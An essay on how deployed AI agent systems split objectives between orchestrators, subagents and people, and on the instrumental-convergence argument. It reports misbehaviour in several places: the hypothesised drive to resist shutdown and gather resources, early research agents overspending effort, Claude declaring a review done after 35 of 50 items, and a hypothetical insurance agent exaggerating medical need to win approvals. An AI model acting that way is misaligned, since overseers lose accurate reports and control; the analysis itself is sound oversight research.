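# Orchestrators and subagents: where open-ended objectives sit in deployed AI agent systems

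## What orchestrators, subagents and open-ended objectives are

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. With tools such as a web search, a file editor or a booking system, it can also look things up and change things outside the conversation. In many agent products of 2024 to 2026, an orchestrator splits a job into pieces and assigns each piece to a subagent. Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code and the research feature of its chatbot Claude both work this way.

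An agent that repairs one bug has a task that ends, but its principal, the person or firm it acts for, usually has an open-ended aim, such as a software company's aim to make money. According to a well-known argument about AI risk, a capable system will gather resources and resist shutdown because both help with almost any goal. The argument applies most strongly to a system whose own goal never ends. If open-ended aims stay with people and firms, and agents only get tasks that finish, then the argument applies less strongly to today's agents. Checking this requires first defining the terms.

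### The agent loop

To run an agent, a program sends a model text containing general instructions, the task and a description of the available tools. If the model's reply contains a request for a tool, in a format that software can read, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, which amounts to a judgement that the job is done, or until the program stops the loop. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024, notes that a task often ends on completion but that developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. A turn is the stretch between an agent's start and the moment it stops or hands back control.

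The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Instructions, tool results and the model's own earlier notes all count toward that limit. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) puts the limit at 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for the agent that leads a research job. The system truncates text beyond that length, so the leading agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the outset. This matters for the question of who holds an objective, because an objective in these systems is stored text that lasts only as long as a person or program keeps supplying it to the model.

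### Workflows, agents and orchestrators

Anthropic's guide of December 2024 distinguishes workflows from agents, and most later discussion relies on that distinction. In a workflow, predefined code paths connect the models and tools, while in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that has one model call write marketing copy and a second translate it is a workflow. So is a program that sorts customer questions into refunds, technical problems and everything else, then passes each type to its own prompt. In both cases a programmer set the order of the steps beforehand. An agent that repairs a fault in a large program can't follow a preset list of steps, because nobody knows at the start which files need changing. Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest arrangement that does the job, which often means not using an agent.

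Orchestrators don't fall clearly on either side of this line. The guide classes its "orchestrator-workers" pattern as a workflow, even though a central model decides the subtasks as it runs. Six months later, the company described its research product, which uses much the same pattern, as a set of agents under a "lead agent". Which component splits the work matters more than the label. An orchestrator is whatever splits work into subtasks and assigns them. If a model does this, it is a lead agent. Ordinary software that decides which model call or agent runs next is orchestration code, and many products use both.

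A subagent is an agent that an orchestrator starts for one assigned subtask, usually with its own context window. In the orchestrator-subagent pattern of Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the subagent gets a single bounded subtask and terminates after returning a result. In the guide's example, an automatic review of a proposed code change, one subagent looks for security holes, another checks test coverage, others look at style and architecture, and the orchestrator merges their reports. The same guide describes "agent teams", whose members stay alive across many assignments and build up familiarity with their part of the work. These workers still take assignments one at a time from a shared queue, so a worker can be long-lived without having an endless objective.

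### Three meanings of "open-ended"

The term "open-ended" causes much of the confusion about agents. When Anthropic recommends agents for "open-ended problems", it means problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or write down a fixed route. Anthropic's account of its research system uses the phrase in the same sense. One job it describes is finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The route isn't fixed in advance, but the job ends when the list is complete.

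People also call a job open-ended when it has no final date, like checking an inbox every hour. We can call this kind of job a standing duty. Anthropic's 2026 guide outlines an example in computer security, where a triage agent sorts incoming alerts and passes them to specialist agents. Alerts keep arriving, but the system can finish dealing with each one. Customer support works the same way, and each case has a definite enough end to be charged for separately. Anthropic reports that several companies charge only for successful resolutions.

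The remaining objectives are those that no state of the world fully satisfies, such as "raise profit". Let *u(s)* be how well a state *s* meets an objective. The objective is bounded if the system can reach a state that fully satisfies it, after which work stops. It is open-ended if, for every reachable state *s*, there is another reachable state *s′* with *u(s′)* > *u(s)*. An open path means that we don't know the route to the objective, which may be bounded or open-ended. A standing duty is a series of bounded objectives *u₁*, *u₂*, *u₃* and so on, one per hour or per alert.

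For the risk argument, an objective is open-ended only if it has no end point, because only then are more money, computing power and years of operation always useful. For example, extra servers add nothing to the list of board members once it is complete.

Standing duties need more care than this division suggests, because it matters whether a software timer or a model's own goal keeps the series of tasks going. If a timer starts a fresh agent every hour to check the inbox, no single run's goal depends on the next hour's check. If a model instead had the whole series as its goal, something like "see to it that the inbox gets checked, indefinitely", still running tomorrow would serve that goal, though acquiring a second data centre hardly would. Some products now do keep a goal in place across many turns.

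A system with a bounded objective can also run endlessly if its developers forget to build in a stopping condition. The 2026 guide warns of reactive loops, in which one agent writes a finding, a second responds, the first responds to that, and the system keeps using tokens without getting closer to an answer. The remedies it lists are a time budget, a rule that stops work after several rounds without new findings, and an agent whose only job is to decide when the answer is good enough.

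### One aim on its way down

Suppose an online shop sells bicycle parts. The owner wants more profit, and no amount would complete that objective. To serve that aim, her manager wants fewer abandoned checkouts, where customers fill a basket and leave without paying. This objective has no practical end point either, because no shop gets the number to zero. The manager suspects slow pages and asks a coding agent for a faster checkout. The coding agent acts as lead agent and starts a subagent to profile one database query, which means measuring where the query spends its time.

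The subagent's task ends once it has measured and reported, but the owner's aim has no end. The end point can be set before or after the work passes from human to machine. As worded, "make the checkout faster" has no end point, since a page that loads in one second could load in half a second. A completion condition supplies one by stating a test that decides whether the work has met its objective. If the manager writes "under two seconds for 95 customers in 100, with all existing tests still passing", she has set the end point. If she writes only "faster", the work continues until the model stops or reaches the limit on rounds, and the manager hasn't chosen the end point in either case.

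She could also have told the agent simply to reduce abandoned checkouts. The agent might then redesign the page, offer discounts, send reminder emails, and start over. An open-ended objective would have moved one level down the chain without anyone saying so. Whether an objective is open-ended has little to do with the size of the task. A request to keep improving one button has no end, although a request to move a whole shop to new software can have a clear one.

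The owner's aim remains after each task is finished, and the next week the manager returns with another task. A series of bounded tasks can serve an open-ended aim for years, as long as someone keeps choosing the next one.

### Why an endless goal is supposed to be dangerous

The underlying argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. His standard example, which also appears in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, is a chess-playing robot that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. The robot can't play chess without power, so it will act to prevent shutdown even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. It will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal, and it has no built-in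 concern for whoever has them now. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) condenses the shutdown argument to the claim that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off.

In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible, which is an open-ended objective. A robot built to win one game by a set time would have much less reason to steal computers. Omohundro also leaves open the possibility of designing against these drives, which he calls "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

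Omohundro uses an argument from economics to explain why a real system would reason like this. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, spending money without ending up better off, and others can exploit it. He expects competition and the system's own self-examination to remove such flaws until it behaves as if it maximised expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value weighted by its probability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, is more cautious about a related claim. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he points out that an agent loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs if it never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit them, and it may save effort by leaving them alone. The pressure towards perfect rationality may therefore be weaker than Omohundro suggests.

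Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. His thesis is that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such aim is self-preservation, which requires only that the final goal extend some way into the future. Another is resource acquisition. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger readership.

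The danger Bostrom describes depends less than one might hope on the goal having no end. He warns about calculating the decimals of pi, which never finishes, but also about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, a task that could be finished. In a footnote, he considers an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. If it maximises expected utility, it could make them and then use further resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all meet the specification. Each check brings less benefit than the last, but the agent keeps checking if nothing else is worth more to it.

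As an invented example, suppose the batch still has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty, and each test halves that chance by finding and repairing faults. The first test adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability of success, the second 0.25, and the *n*th 1/2ⁿ. Every gain is above zero, so an agent that loses nothing by testing never stops. If the agent instead counts each test as a loss equal to 0.01 percentage points of success, it stops after the sixth, because the seventh would add less than 0.008. Bostrom states this condition in the footnote, where he says the unlimited pursuit arises if there is "no relevant cost to the agent".

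So stating an end point in a task is not enough to limit an ideal maximiser. The end point needs a penalty to go with it, or the agent needs a design that doesn't maximise. Even then, a bounded task gives the agent some reason to stay switched on until the work is finished. With a penalty, the end point limits how long that reason lasts and how many resources are worth having. Bostrom adds that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may not find them worth acquiring, which describes a coding agent on a bicycle shop's server fairly well. It is an empirical question whether such an agent behaves anything like an ideal maximiser, and whether a bounded task removes the pressure to stay on and acquire resources in practice.

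### Bounded services, and the case that they won't last

K. Eric Drexler, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought the idea of a single goal-driven mind was a poor guide to where AI was heading. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform tasks for people, including developing new services, under concrete human goals. He accepted Bostrom's premise that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal, and inferred from it that very high intelligence can also go with bounded goals, which make up most useful work.

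His reasoning applies to orchestrators because it covers the layer that plans and delegates. He argues that consulting users, selecting and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality and upgrading components are all tasks with limits on scope and duration. They also have to finish without undue cost or delay, a constraint missing from the 32 paperclips example. The convergent aims don't disappear in his account, since the economy as a whole already pursues resources, better technology and its own continuation, through local incentives and without any one agent planning it. He makes an exception for autonomous corporations that apply broad understanding to unconstrained profit maximisation, which he says could "engender enormous risks".

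Parts of the proposal have held up better than others. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, objects that it neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers now adapt to many uses, and that it left the impression that each task would have a separate model trained from scratch. Drexler's own review, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, concedes that language models diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but finds that the abstract scheme fits quite well. Both assessments can be right, because the subagent that profiles the shop's query may run on a model that could also plan the shop's advertising. Its instructions, tools and budget then limit its job much more than any narrowness of skill does. Drexler allowed for this with the example of machine translation, where the best system would have very broad knowledge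 of the world but use it for one well-bounded task.

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the best-known argument for doubting that such limits will hold. It came out three years before Drexler's report and responds to a different proposal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which computes and displays the best route but leaves a person to decide whether to drive. Branwen argues that competition will displace such tools, for two reasons.

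One reason is speed and convenience. If a human who approves each decision accounts for half the time a process takes, then no improvement in the machine can make the process more than twice as fast. A competitor who removes the human doesn't have that limit. Customers also want results more than advice. In finance, Branwen writes, "we want a money pump spitting cash at us". The other reason is intelligence. A system that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn better than one that can't. And since an agent can always refrain from acting, it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to refrain. Branwen grants that law, regulation and fear of disaster may slow the change, but he expects the pressure to persist.

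The market has moved toward agents over tools, as Branwen argued it would. Companies sell products that run code and edit files, and Anthropic's guide tells developers to trust the model over many turns when the steps can't be fixed in advance. But his argument is mostly about who carries out the steps of a task. A shop can let an agent do all the work of speeding up its checkout and still choose what the agent works on next. The argument supports open-ended objectives only if a human who chooses the next task is also a bottleneck worth removing. Branwen would presumably accept that premise, as the money pump example suggests. Drexler denies something close to it. He writes that fast tactical situations may call for machine speed, but that people can make strategic choices at their own pace, with excellent advice, and lose little by doing so. Branwen's premise looks plausible for a trading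 firm, but much less so for a bicycle shop that changes its priorities once a month.

### Six decisions

In deployed systems, an objective rarely has a single holder, though Drexler and Branwen both mostly write as if it did. A person can state an objective, a model can split it, and a few lines of code can end it. The question "who holds the goal?" therefore has to be split into six: who states the objective, who splits it, who starts the next step, who judges whether it has been met, who may change or end it, and who sets its budget and permissions. "Who" can be a person, a program or a model. The table applies these questions to the checkout task, assuming the manager wrote a proper completion condition.

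| Decision | In the bicycle shop | Elsewhere it could be |
|---|---|---|
| State the objective | The manager, in her request | A lead agent that writes a subagent's brief |
| Split it into subtasks | The lead agent | A programmer, in advance |
| Start the next step | The loop, when the model requests a tool | A clock, or a person who clicks "continue" |
| Judge it met | Automatic speed measurements and tests | The model itself, or a second model |
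| Change or end it | The manager, or the limit on rounds | A model with permission to rewrite its goal |
| Set budget and permissions | The shop's administrator | The vendor's default settings |

Some of these decisions matter more than others to the risk argument. A model that splits work and starts its own next steps has an open path and a great deal of independence, but someone else may still have given its objective a firm end. A model that states its own next objective, or judges without any outside test whether it has done enough, is closer to Omohundro's chess robot, even if each of its steps is trivial. Budgets matter because a hard limit on time or money stops the kind of extra checking in the paperclip example, whether or not the model itself penalizes it.

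## Business workflows in which people fix the steps

Companies that automate the handling of refunds, insurance paperwork or IT faults usually give a model less freedom than the bicycle shop's coding agent had, which split its own work and chose its own steps. A designer lays out the process beforehand, orchestration code moves each case through it, and a model does the parts that require reading, writing or judgement. ServiceNow, Microsoft and Salesforce sell software for building such processes, and their instructions to customers show in some detail which decisions the designer keeps.

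### From trigger to result

Large organisations use ServiceNow's platform to track IT faults, which the company calls incidents. ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide* includes a complete example of a process that starts automatically. When someone reports a fault, the platform creates a record, and a trigger fires if the record's priority is 1 or 2, the most urgent grades. Code then copies the incident's number into a template, which produces the objective "Analyze high priority incident" followed by the number. Only the number changes between runs, and the model does not choose what to work on.

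The objective goes to two agents, one that looks up the incident's details and one that examines patterns. In written instructions, the designer sets that order, asks for a presentation of the findings, and ends with "NEVER modify without user approval". A short script sets the agents to use the permissions of the employee handling the incident. The process runs in "copilot" mode unless the designer switches it to "autopilot". According to the trade publication TechTarget, ServiceNow offers a choice between a supervised mode, in which agents need human approval for everything they do, and a fully autonomous mode.

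In ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows*, a field marked "Supervised by" shows who must approve the next step or answer the agent's question, and the screen separates cases that are ready for review from completed ones. Administrators can later look up who approved an action. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, lists the ServiceNow user's role as "designer", which describes how the user sets up the agent but not how independently it runs afterwards.

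The ban on changes without approval is only a written instruction, which a model can misread. Limiting a model's tools restricts it more firmly. Another agent in the same guide, which helps staff with incidents, has only a web search and a lookup that returns five fields of an incident record, so it can't change a record even if it misreads its instructions.

Triggers can also fire when an email arrives or on a daily, weekly or monthly schedule. A scheduled trigger keeps an ongoing duty going by starting the work again at each interval. ServiceNow's *Exploring Now Assist AI agents*, updated in June 2026, tells customers that without a workflow their agents "don't know when or what to work on".

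### How much the model gets to choose

Microsoft's Copilot Studio leaves more decisions to the model. According to Microsoft, a planner, which is itself a language model, turns a message or an event into an ordered list of steps, and the software then runs the list. The planner picks from tools, sources of knowledge, other agents and "topics", which are reusable pieces of conversation. The order of steps can therefore differ from case to case, and designers control the process mostly by choosing which options the planner has. The planner selects largely by name, and Microsoft warns that when a user wants a translation, it is less likely to pick a tool called "Flow1" than one called "TranslateText".

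For anything risky, Microsoft recommends taking the choice away again. Its guidance describes three layers of control:

- Payments, deletions and other irreversible actions follow a fixed script that the planner can't alter.
- Medium-risk work goes ahead up to a set point. An agent might draft a reply that a manager has to review, or handle requests up to a certain value and pass on the rest.
- Questions, lookups and simple requests are left to the planner, within general policies.

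The designer has to sort every action into one of these layers. Permissions deserve as much attention. When an event starts the agent with no user present, its actions run on the maker's credentials, the access rights of whoever built it. A designer with broad access who automates a small chore can therefore give the agent far more access than the chore needs.

*Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, a Salesforce engineering post by Mui from July 2026, describes a test of an early refund agent. An engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to pay the refund. Salesforce then represented the process as a graph, in which each node is a task and each connection is a permitted move to the next task. Mui's rule of thumb is to ask how much subjectiveness each step can tolerate. An identity check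 can tolerate none, and the refund node now can't run until a separate function has confirmed the customer's identity. The model still decides how to ask politely for an order number.

Salesforce's *The Agentforce Guide to Context Engineering* describes what happens each time a customer writes in. A router matches the message to a "subagent". Any scripted actions run before the model sees the instructions. The model then receives the instructions, the conversation so far and the list of available actions. It replies, asks a question or picks an action. If it picks an action, fixed follow-up logic runs before the model chooses again. Finally, the software checks that the answer is based on retrieved information and stays within scope.

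Salesforce now uses "subagent" for what it used to call a topic, a bundle of instructions and permitted actions for one kind of request. This may not be a subagent in the usual sense. The amount of control is adjustable, and Kharrat, a director of product management at Salesforce, describes six levels, from letting the model select actions without any instructions up to a full script.

### Supervisors that only route

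In these products, a component called a "supervisor" or "orchestrator" often mainly routes requests, though its name suggests that it holds the system's goals. ServiceNow's AI Agent Orchestrator passes requests from one agent to another, gets missing information from the user, and takes a task back when an agent is stuck. Salesforce's router picks a destination for each message. Mui reports that Salesforce uses fairly small models for this, with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and that many routing decisions take about 50 milliseconds.

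A router of this kind picks the destination that best fits a message from a given list. It can choose badly and send a customer with a billing problem to the shipping agent. But it doesn't write objectives, add destinations, or decide whether the customer's problem counts as solved. It makes only part of one of the six decisions, the decision to start the next step.

Salesforce also describes a "concierge-style" orchestrator that splits a question about both billing and shipping between two specialists and merges their answers. Splitting a request takes more judgement than forwarding it, but the customer still makes the request and the designer provides the specialists.

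### What firms had in production in 2025

Vendors' guides show what customers can build, which may differ a good deal from what they actually build. The most detailed evidence on what they actually build comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and six in the final pilot phase, and surveyed 306 practitioners online. The main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

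In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the agent followed a predefined workflow. Some of these workflows had more than 20 subtasks and fixed points where the agent looked things up. Only one team let agents explore without constraint. Those agents worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the working environment, and their final output had to pass automated software checks.

The survey asked how many steps a system can run before it needs user input, where a step is a single action such as a model call or a tool call. Of the 60 respondents with deployed systems who answered, 47 per cent said fewer than five and 22 per cent said five to ten. The study's headline figure is 68 per cent at ten steps or fewer. About 17 per cent reported tens of steps, and 7 per cent had no explicit limit.

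The 68 per cent figure is good evidence that most of these agents work in short bursts, but weaker evidence that a person reviews what they do. Pan and colleagues describe it as the share of systems that stop for human intervention within ten steps, although the question was about when the system requires a user's input. A chatbot that answers in three steps and then waits for the next question belongs in the lowest group, even if nobody checks the answer.

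Human checking was the most common way to evaluate output, used by 74 per cent of the 31 respondents who answered that question. Some of the interviewed teams used a second model as a judge, and all of those combined it with human review. They described sending answers that the judge scores poorly to an expert, who also checks a set share, such as 5 per cent, of those it scores well. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent diagnoses faults in a company's servers and proposes repairs, but an engineer decides what to run.

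The main reason for this caution is concern about reliability. When respondents ranked their difficulties, 38 per cent put core technical performance first, far more than any other category. This category includes consistent and correct behaviour. Interviewees also said agents that plan for themselves behave unpredictably, and that limiting the number of steps keeps time and cost under control.

The problem is worse because many business tasks have no equivalent of the compiler and tests that check a coding agent's work. Building a substitute is slow. One team spent months putting together about 40 test scenarios, then six more months expanding the set to roughly 100. Fifteen of the 20 teams worked without a benchmark (a set of test questions with known answers) and relied on methods such as user feedback and live comparisons between versions.

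Pan and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They collected the data between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. They found participants through professional networks and events for agent developers, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The answers are builders' own reports, and nobody audited the systems. Even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either side of the 68 per cent, and this sample wasn't random. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. The finding that most teams chose tight limits seems fairly reliable, but the exact share doesn't.

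### An insurance request, step by step

One of the interview cases shows how little of the overall objective an agent may need. The agent in this case helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval and get them accepted. It always looks up coverage first, then reviews medical necessity, then searches for risks. Pan and colleagues simplified the sequence to protect the company's identity, so the details that follow are invented.

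Suppose a doctor wants a scan of a patient's knee. Orchestration code starts the coverage lookup, and the model finds the patient's policy and reports whether it covers such scans. The code then starts the medical-necessity review, in which the model compares the doctor's notes with the insurer's criteria and has to deal with vague wording and missing dates. In the last step, the model looks for possible problems, such as a recent scan of the same knee.

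The designer states the objective, splits it into steps and fixes what each step must produce, and the model decides how to produce it. A step ends when its output exists, whether or not that output is correct. Errors often show up only later, through events outside the workflow. According to Pan and colleagues, agents used in insurance get their real feedback from events such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. This feedback arrives slowly and is hard to turn into an automatic check.

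The model makes one decision with larger consequences. While searching for risks, it can judge whether the case needs a person, and a mistake could leave a case that needed human review without it. The designer could replace this judgment with a rule, such as sending every request above a certain cost to a nurse, much like the value limits in Microsoft's middle layer. The decision still isn't open-ended, because the agent decides who should look at this request and then moves on to the next patient.

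### Where the firm's aim sits

The firms behind these agents do have open-ended aims. Among 66 respondents with deployed systems, 80 per cent gave higher productivity as a reason for building the agent, and 72 per cent gave fewer hours of human work. Managers consider these aims when they decide whether to build the agent, which customers should get it and how much to spend. The insurance agent can look up a policy without being given these aims.

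Interviewed teams commonly compare how long a job takes with and without the agent, and developers revise its instructions in response to results. People carry out this open-ended optimisation between runs, so the aim reaches the agent indirectly, through the revised instructions. Developers also set hard limits on steps or model calls, usually by rule of thumb.

Two changes could bring the aim closer to the software. One is to write the target into the agent's instructions. ServiceNow's objective template is a line of text, and a designer could write "get as many requests approved as possible" there instead of naming a single incident or request. An AI agent handling insurance requests with that objective would have a reason to exaggerate how badly a patient needs a scan. The fixed order of steps wouldn't prevent this, because the agent could do it within the medical-necessity review.

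The other change is to automate the revision of the agent's instructions. About 9 per cent of the respondents with deployed systems used a prompt optimiser, a program that rewrites an agent's instructions to raise a score, and about 4 per cent let agents write their own instructions. If the score can always go higher, the optimiser would have an open-ended objective, while the agent would still handle one request at a time. Whether this matters depends heavily on the score. Optimising for correct policy lookups seems fairly harmless, but optimising for approvals would build the exaggeration into the instructions even though no one asked for it.

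### Will the steps stay fixed?

Restrictions on agents should fade as models improve if firms impose them only because current models make mistakes, but they could last if they serve some other purpose. Pan and colleagues see them as a deliberate trade of capability for control, and allow that keeping a person in the loop may remain a design principle. Mui argues more strongly that business software will keep needing fixed rules, whatever the model. Salesforce has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the layer that enforces those rules, but the argument is still convincing for some steps. For example, a few lines of code can establish whether a customer has passed an identity check, at almost no cost. A better model would be harder to fool, but using one for this check would gain little.

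By contrast, builders say they fix the order of ordinary steps mostly because models are unreliable. If they are right, control should loosen first where mistakes are easy to catch. The interviews fit this pattern, although they involve only a few teams. The team that let its agents operate freely had automatic checks on the final output, and another gave its agents more autonomy by having some of them check others' work. Several more teams were experimenting with agents that choose the next step.

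Speed could push in the same direction, although the human bottleneck in Gwern Branwen's argument doesn't seem to slow work much so far. Two-thirds of the deployed systems can take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewees said their agents were still ten times faster than human staff. But if a job that once took an hour now takes the agent five minutes and a reviewer ten, removing the reviewer would make the process three times as fast. As agents get quicker, review takes up a larger share of the total time, and I doubt firms will ignore that for routine work.

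When Pan and colleagues included systems that weren't yet in use, the number of steps without user input went up. These prototypes may show what future products will do, or their builders may restrict them before release. Pan and colleagues favor the second interpretation, but their survey covered each system only once, so it can't settle the question.

Evidence from 2026 comes mostly from vendors, and it suggests that Microsoft has loosened control while Salesforce has tightened it. *Orchestrate copilot topics and actions with generative AI (preview)*, an older Microsoft document, describes matching a user's words against trigger phrases as the standard method and letting a model choose as an option. Salesforce began with a design that relied on a prompted model and later moved to graphs and scripts. The two products now look rather alike, with a model choosing freely in some places and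 code deciding in others. Oracle advertises a similar mixture, with "dynamic path selection" inside a fixed control flow.

ServiceNow has gone further in its branding, naming a line of agents Autonomous Workforce. TechTarget notes that the first of them, a specialist in basic IT support, does low-level work of a kind some companies were already comfortable automating. We can't tell from product announcements how customers set the controls, and repeating the 2025 survey would give better evidence than more announcements. Giving agents more freedom over the steps also wouldn't change where the task ends. A refund agent that chooses its own steps can still stop once the customer has received the money or a refusal.

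## How a lead agent plans and delegates

A question such as "Which companies make AI agents?" has a less obvious end point than a refund case, because there might always be one more company to find, and nobody can write down the steps in advance. Products that handle such questions have a lead agent plan the work. That agent makes several decisions, including when to stop, that designers made themselves in the business workflows.

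### From a question to a cited report

In Anthropic's June 2025 description of Claude's Research feature, the user states the objective by typing a question and has no further part in the process until the report arrives. Anthropic's example question is about the AI agent companies of 2025.

Code starts the lead agent, which assesses how complex the question is, which tools fit it and how many subagents to use. The agent then writes a plan and saves it to a separate memory in case the job outgrows its context window. If that happens, the code controls what happens to the text that no longer fits.

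The lead agent then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each a part of the question. The model chooses how many to create and what each should look for. Each subagent runs its own searches, assesses the results and adjusts its next query. The code makes the lead agent wait until the whole group has finished. Meanwhile, it can't redirect a subagent that has gone off track, and one slow search can delay the whole process.

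The lead agent merges the subagents' findings and decides, on its own judgement alone, whether they are enough to end the search. If they aren't, it creates more subagents or changes its strategy. Once the search ends, a citation agent locates the passages that support each claim, and the finished report goes to the user. The designers fixed the citation step, so it runs whatever the lead agent found.

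### What the extra agents buy

Anthropic reports that this arrangement scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent on a research test that the company wrote and ran itself. The gain is relative, so a rise from 40 points to 76 would be about that large. The lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, while the single agent ran on Opus 4. Anthropic says the advantage is greatest for questions that split into many independent searches, like the list of board members.

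In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many as a chat. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. The number of tokens, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95 per cent.

Much of the 90.2 per cent gain may therefore come from nearly four times as much reading, and less of it from clever delegation. Anthropic largely accepts this and says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens. A fairer test would give the single agent the same token budget, but it probably couldn't use all of it well, because everything it reads has to fit in one context window. Splitting the reading among subagents gets around that limit. Model quality also matters, since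 upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger gain than doubling the older model's token budget.

If more searching usually improves the answer a little, a lead agent without limits has a reason to keep searching. Early versions of the system did this, sometimes to an absurd extent.

### Where the end point comes from

Some early agents created 50 subagents for a simple question. Others kept working when they already had enough results, or searched the web endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Anthropic's explanation is that agents struggle to judge how much effort a task needs, though from the outside the behavior looks a little like the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro predicted.

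The missing source shows how a simple request can run without end. A search for a document normally ends when the agent finds it, but if the document doesn't exist, someone has to give the agent another reason to stop.

Anthropic wrote such reasons into the lead agent's instructions, as rules that match effort to the question:

- Simple fact-finding gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls.
- A direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, or between 20 and 60 calls in all.
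- Complex research can use more than ten subagents, each with a clearly separate responsibility.

If every further tool call slightly improves a report, "write the best possible report" has no end point. An effort rule changes the task to "write the best report you can in about *N* calls", which gives the agent a stopping point. The rule has the same effect as the penalty in the example of the 32 paperclips, where a small deduction for each test made the agent stop after six.

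Bostrom's penalty is part of what the agent maximises, so the agent has a reason to stop, whereas Anthropic's rules are instructions that a model can ignore or misapply if it misjudges a question's complexity. Anthropic still has a strong commercial reason to keep the lead agent from treating small questions as large ones. The system uses 15 times the tokens of a chat, which Anthropic acknowledges only makes sense for tasks valuable enough to justify the bill.

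### An orchestrator that checks for progress

Seven months before Anthropic's account, Microsoft researchers had built a lead agent with a more explicit procedure for getting unstuck. The orchestrator in *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) directs four other agents, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. It keeps two written records. The task ledger holds the facts it has, facts it needs to look up or work out, educated guesses, and a plan. The progress ledger covers the current state of the work.

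Before each step, the orchestrator records in the progress ledger whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do. A counter goes up whenever the ledger shows a loop or a lack of progress. In the published experiments, once the count exceeded two, the orchestrator had to stop, reflect on what had gone wrong, and rewrite the task ledger and the plan. All the agents then cleared their contexts and started on the new plan.

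The counter limits how long the team can persist with a failing plan, but it doesn't end the job, because a new plan restarts the process. The job ends when the orchestrator answers yes to the first question or the team reaches the developer's limit on attempts or time. The orchestrator then gives a final answer or, failing that, its best guess.

Magentic-One completed 38 per cent of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants, a competitive score in 2024. It always returns an answer, even if only a guess, so most of its GAIA runs presumably ended with a wrong one. The figure is old, but an orchestrator's statement that it has satisfied a request still doesn't prove that it has.

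A successor, *Magentic-UI* (July 2025), gives part of the planning back to the user. The orchestrator still proposes how to split the job, but the user must agree to the plan before any work begins. If the orchestrator needs a new plan partway through, the user has to approve that too.

### When the model writes the orchestration code

In late May 2026, Anthropic released a feature of Claude Code in which the model plans by writing a program. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that Claude writes a script for the user's task and separate software then runs it. In a short example, the script asks one subagent to list every file in a folder, then starts one subagent per file to look for missing security checks and returns whatever they find. The list of files stays in the script, and only the findings go into Claude's context.

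Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for moving the plan out of the model's context and into a script. Claude sometimes stops early and declares the job done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them. Over a long job, it can also lose track of the original objective, because each automatic summary of earlier work drops details such as "don't do X". A loop in the script covers all 50 items, and the objective written there stays the same throughout the job.

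This blurs the distinction between workflows and agents. While the script runs, code determines what happens next, as in the insurance workflow, but a model wrote that code minutes earlier for one task. If the user saves the script and reuses it, it becomes an ordinary fixed workflow, except that a model wrote it.

The script also needs a stopping rule, and Anthropic's sample requests show how users can supply one. In one, the user asks Claude to keep fixing errors until an automatic check passes "or two rounds in a row make no progress". In another, the user asks it to look for unreliable tests and stop once two rounds find nothing new. Counting rounds gives the script a clear point at which to stop, since nobody can know that a program has no unreliable tests left. Users can also include a token cap in the request.

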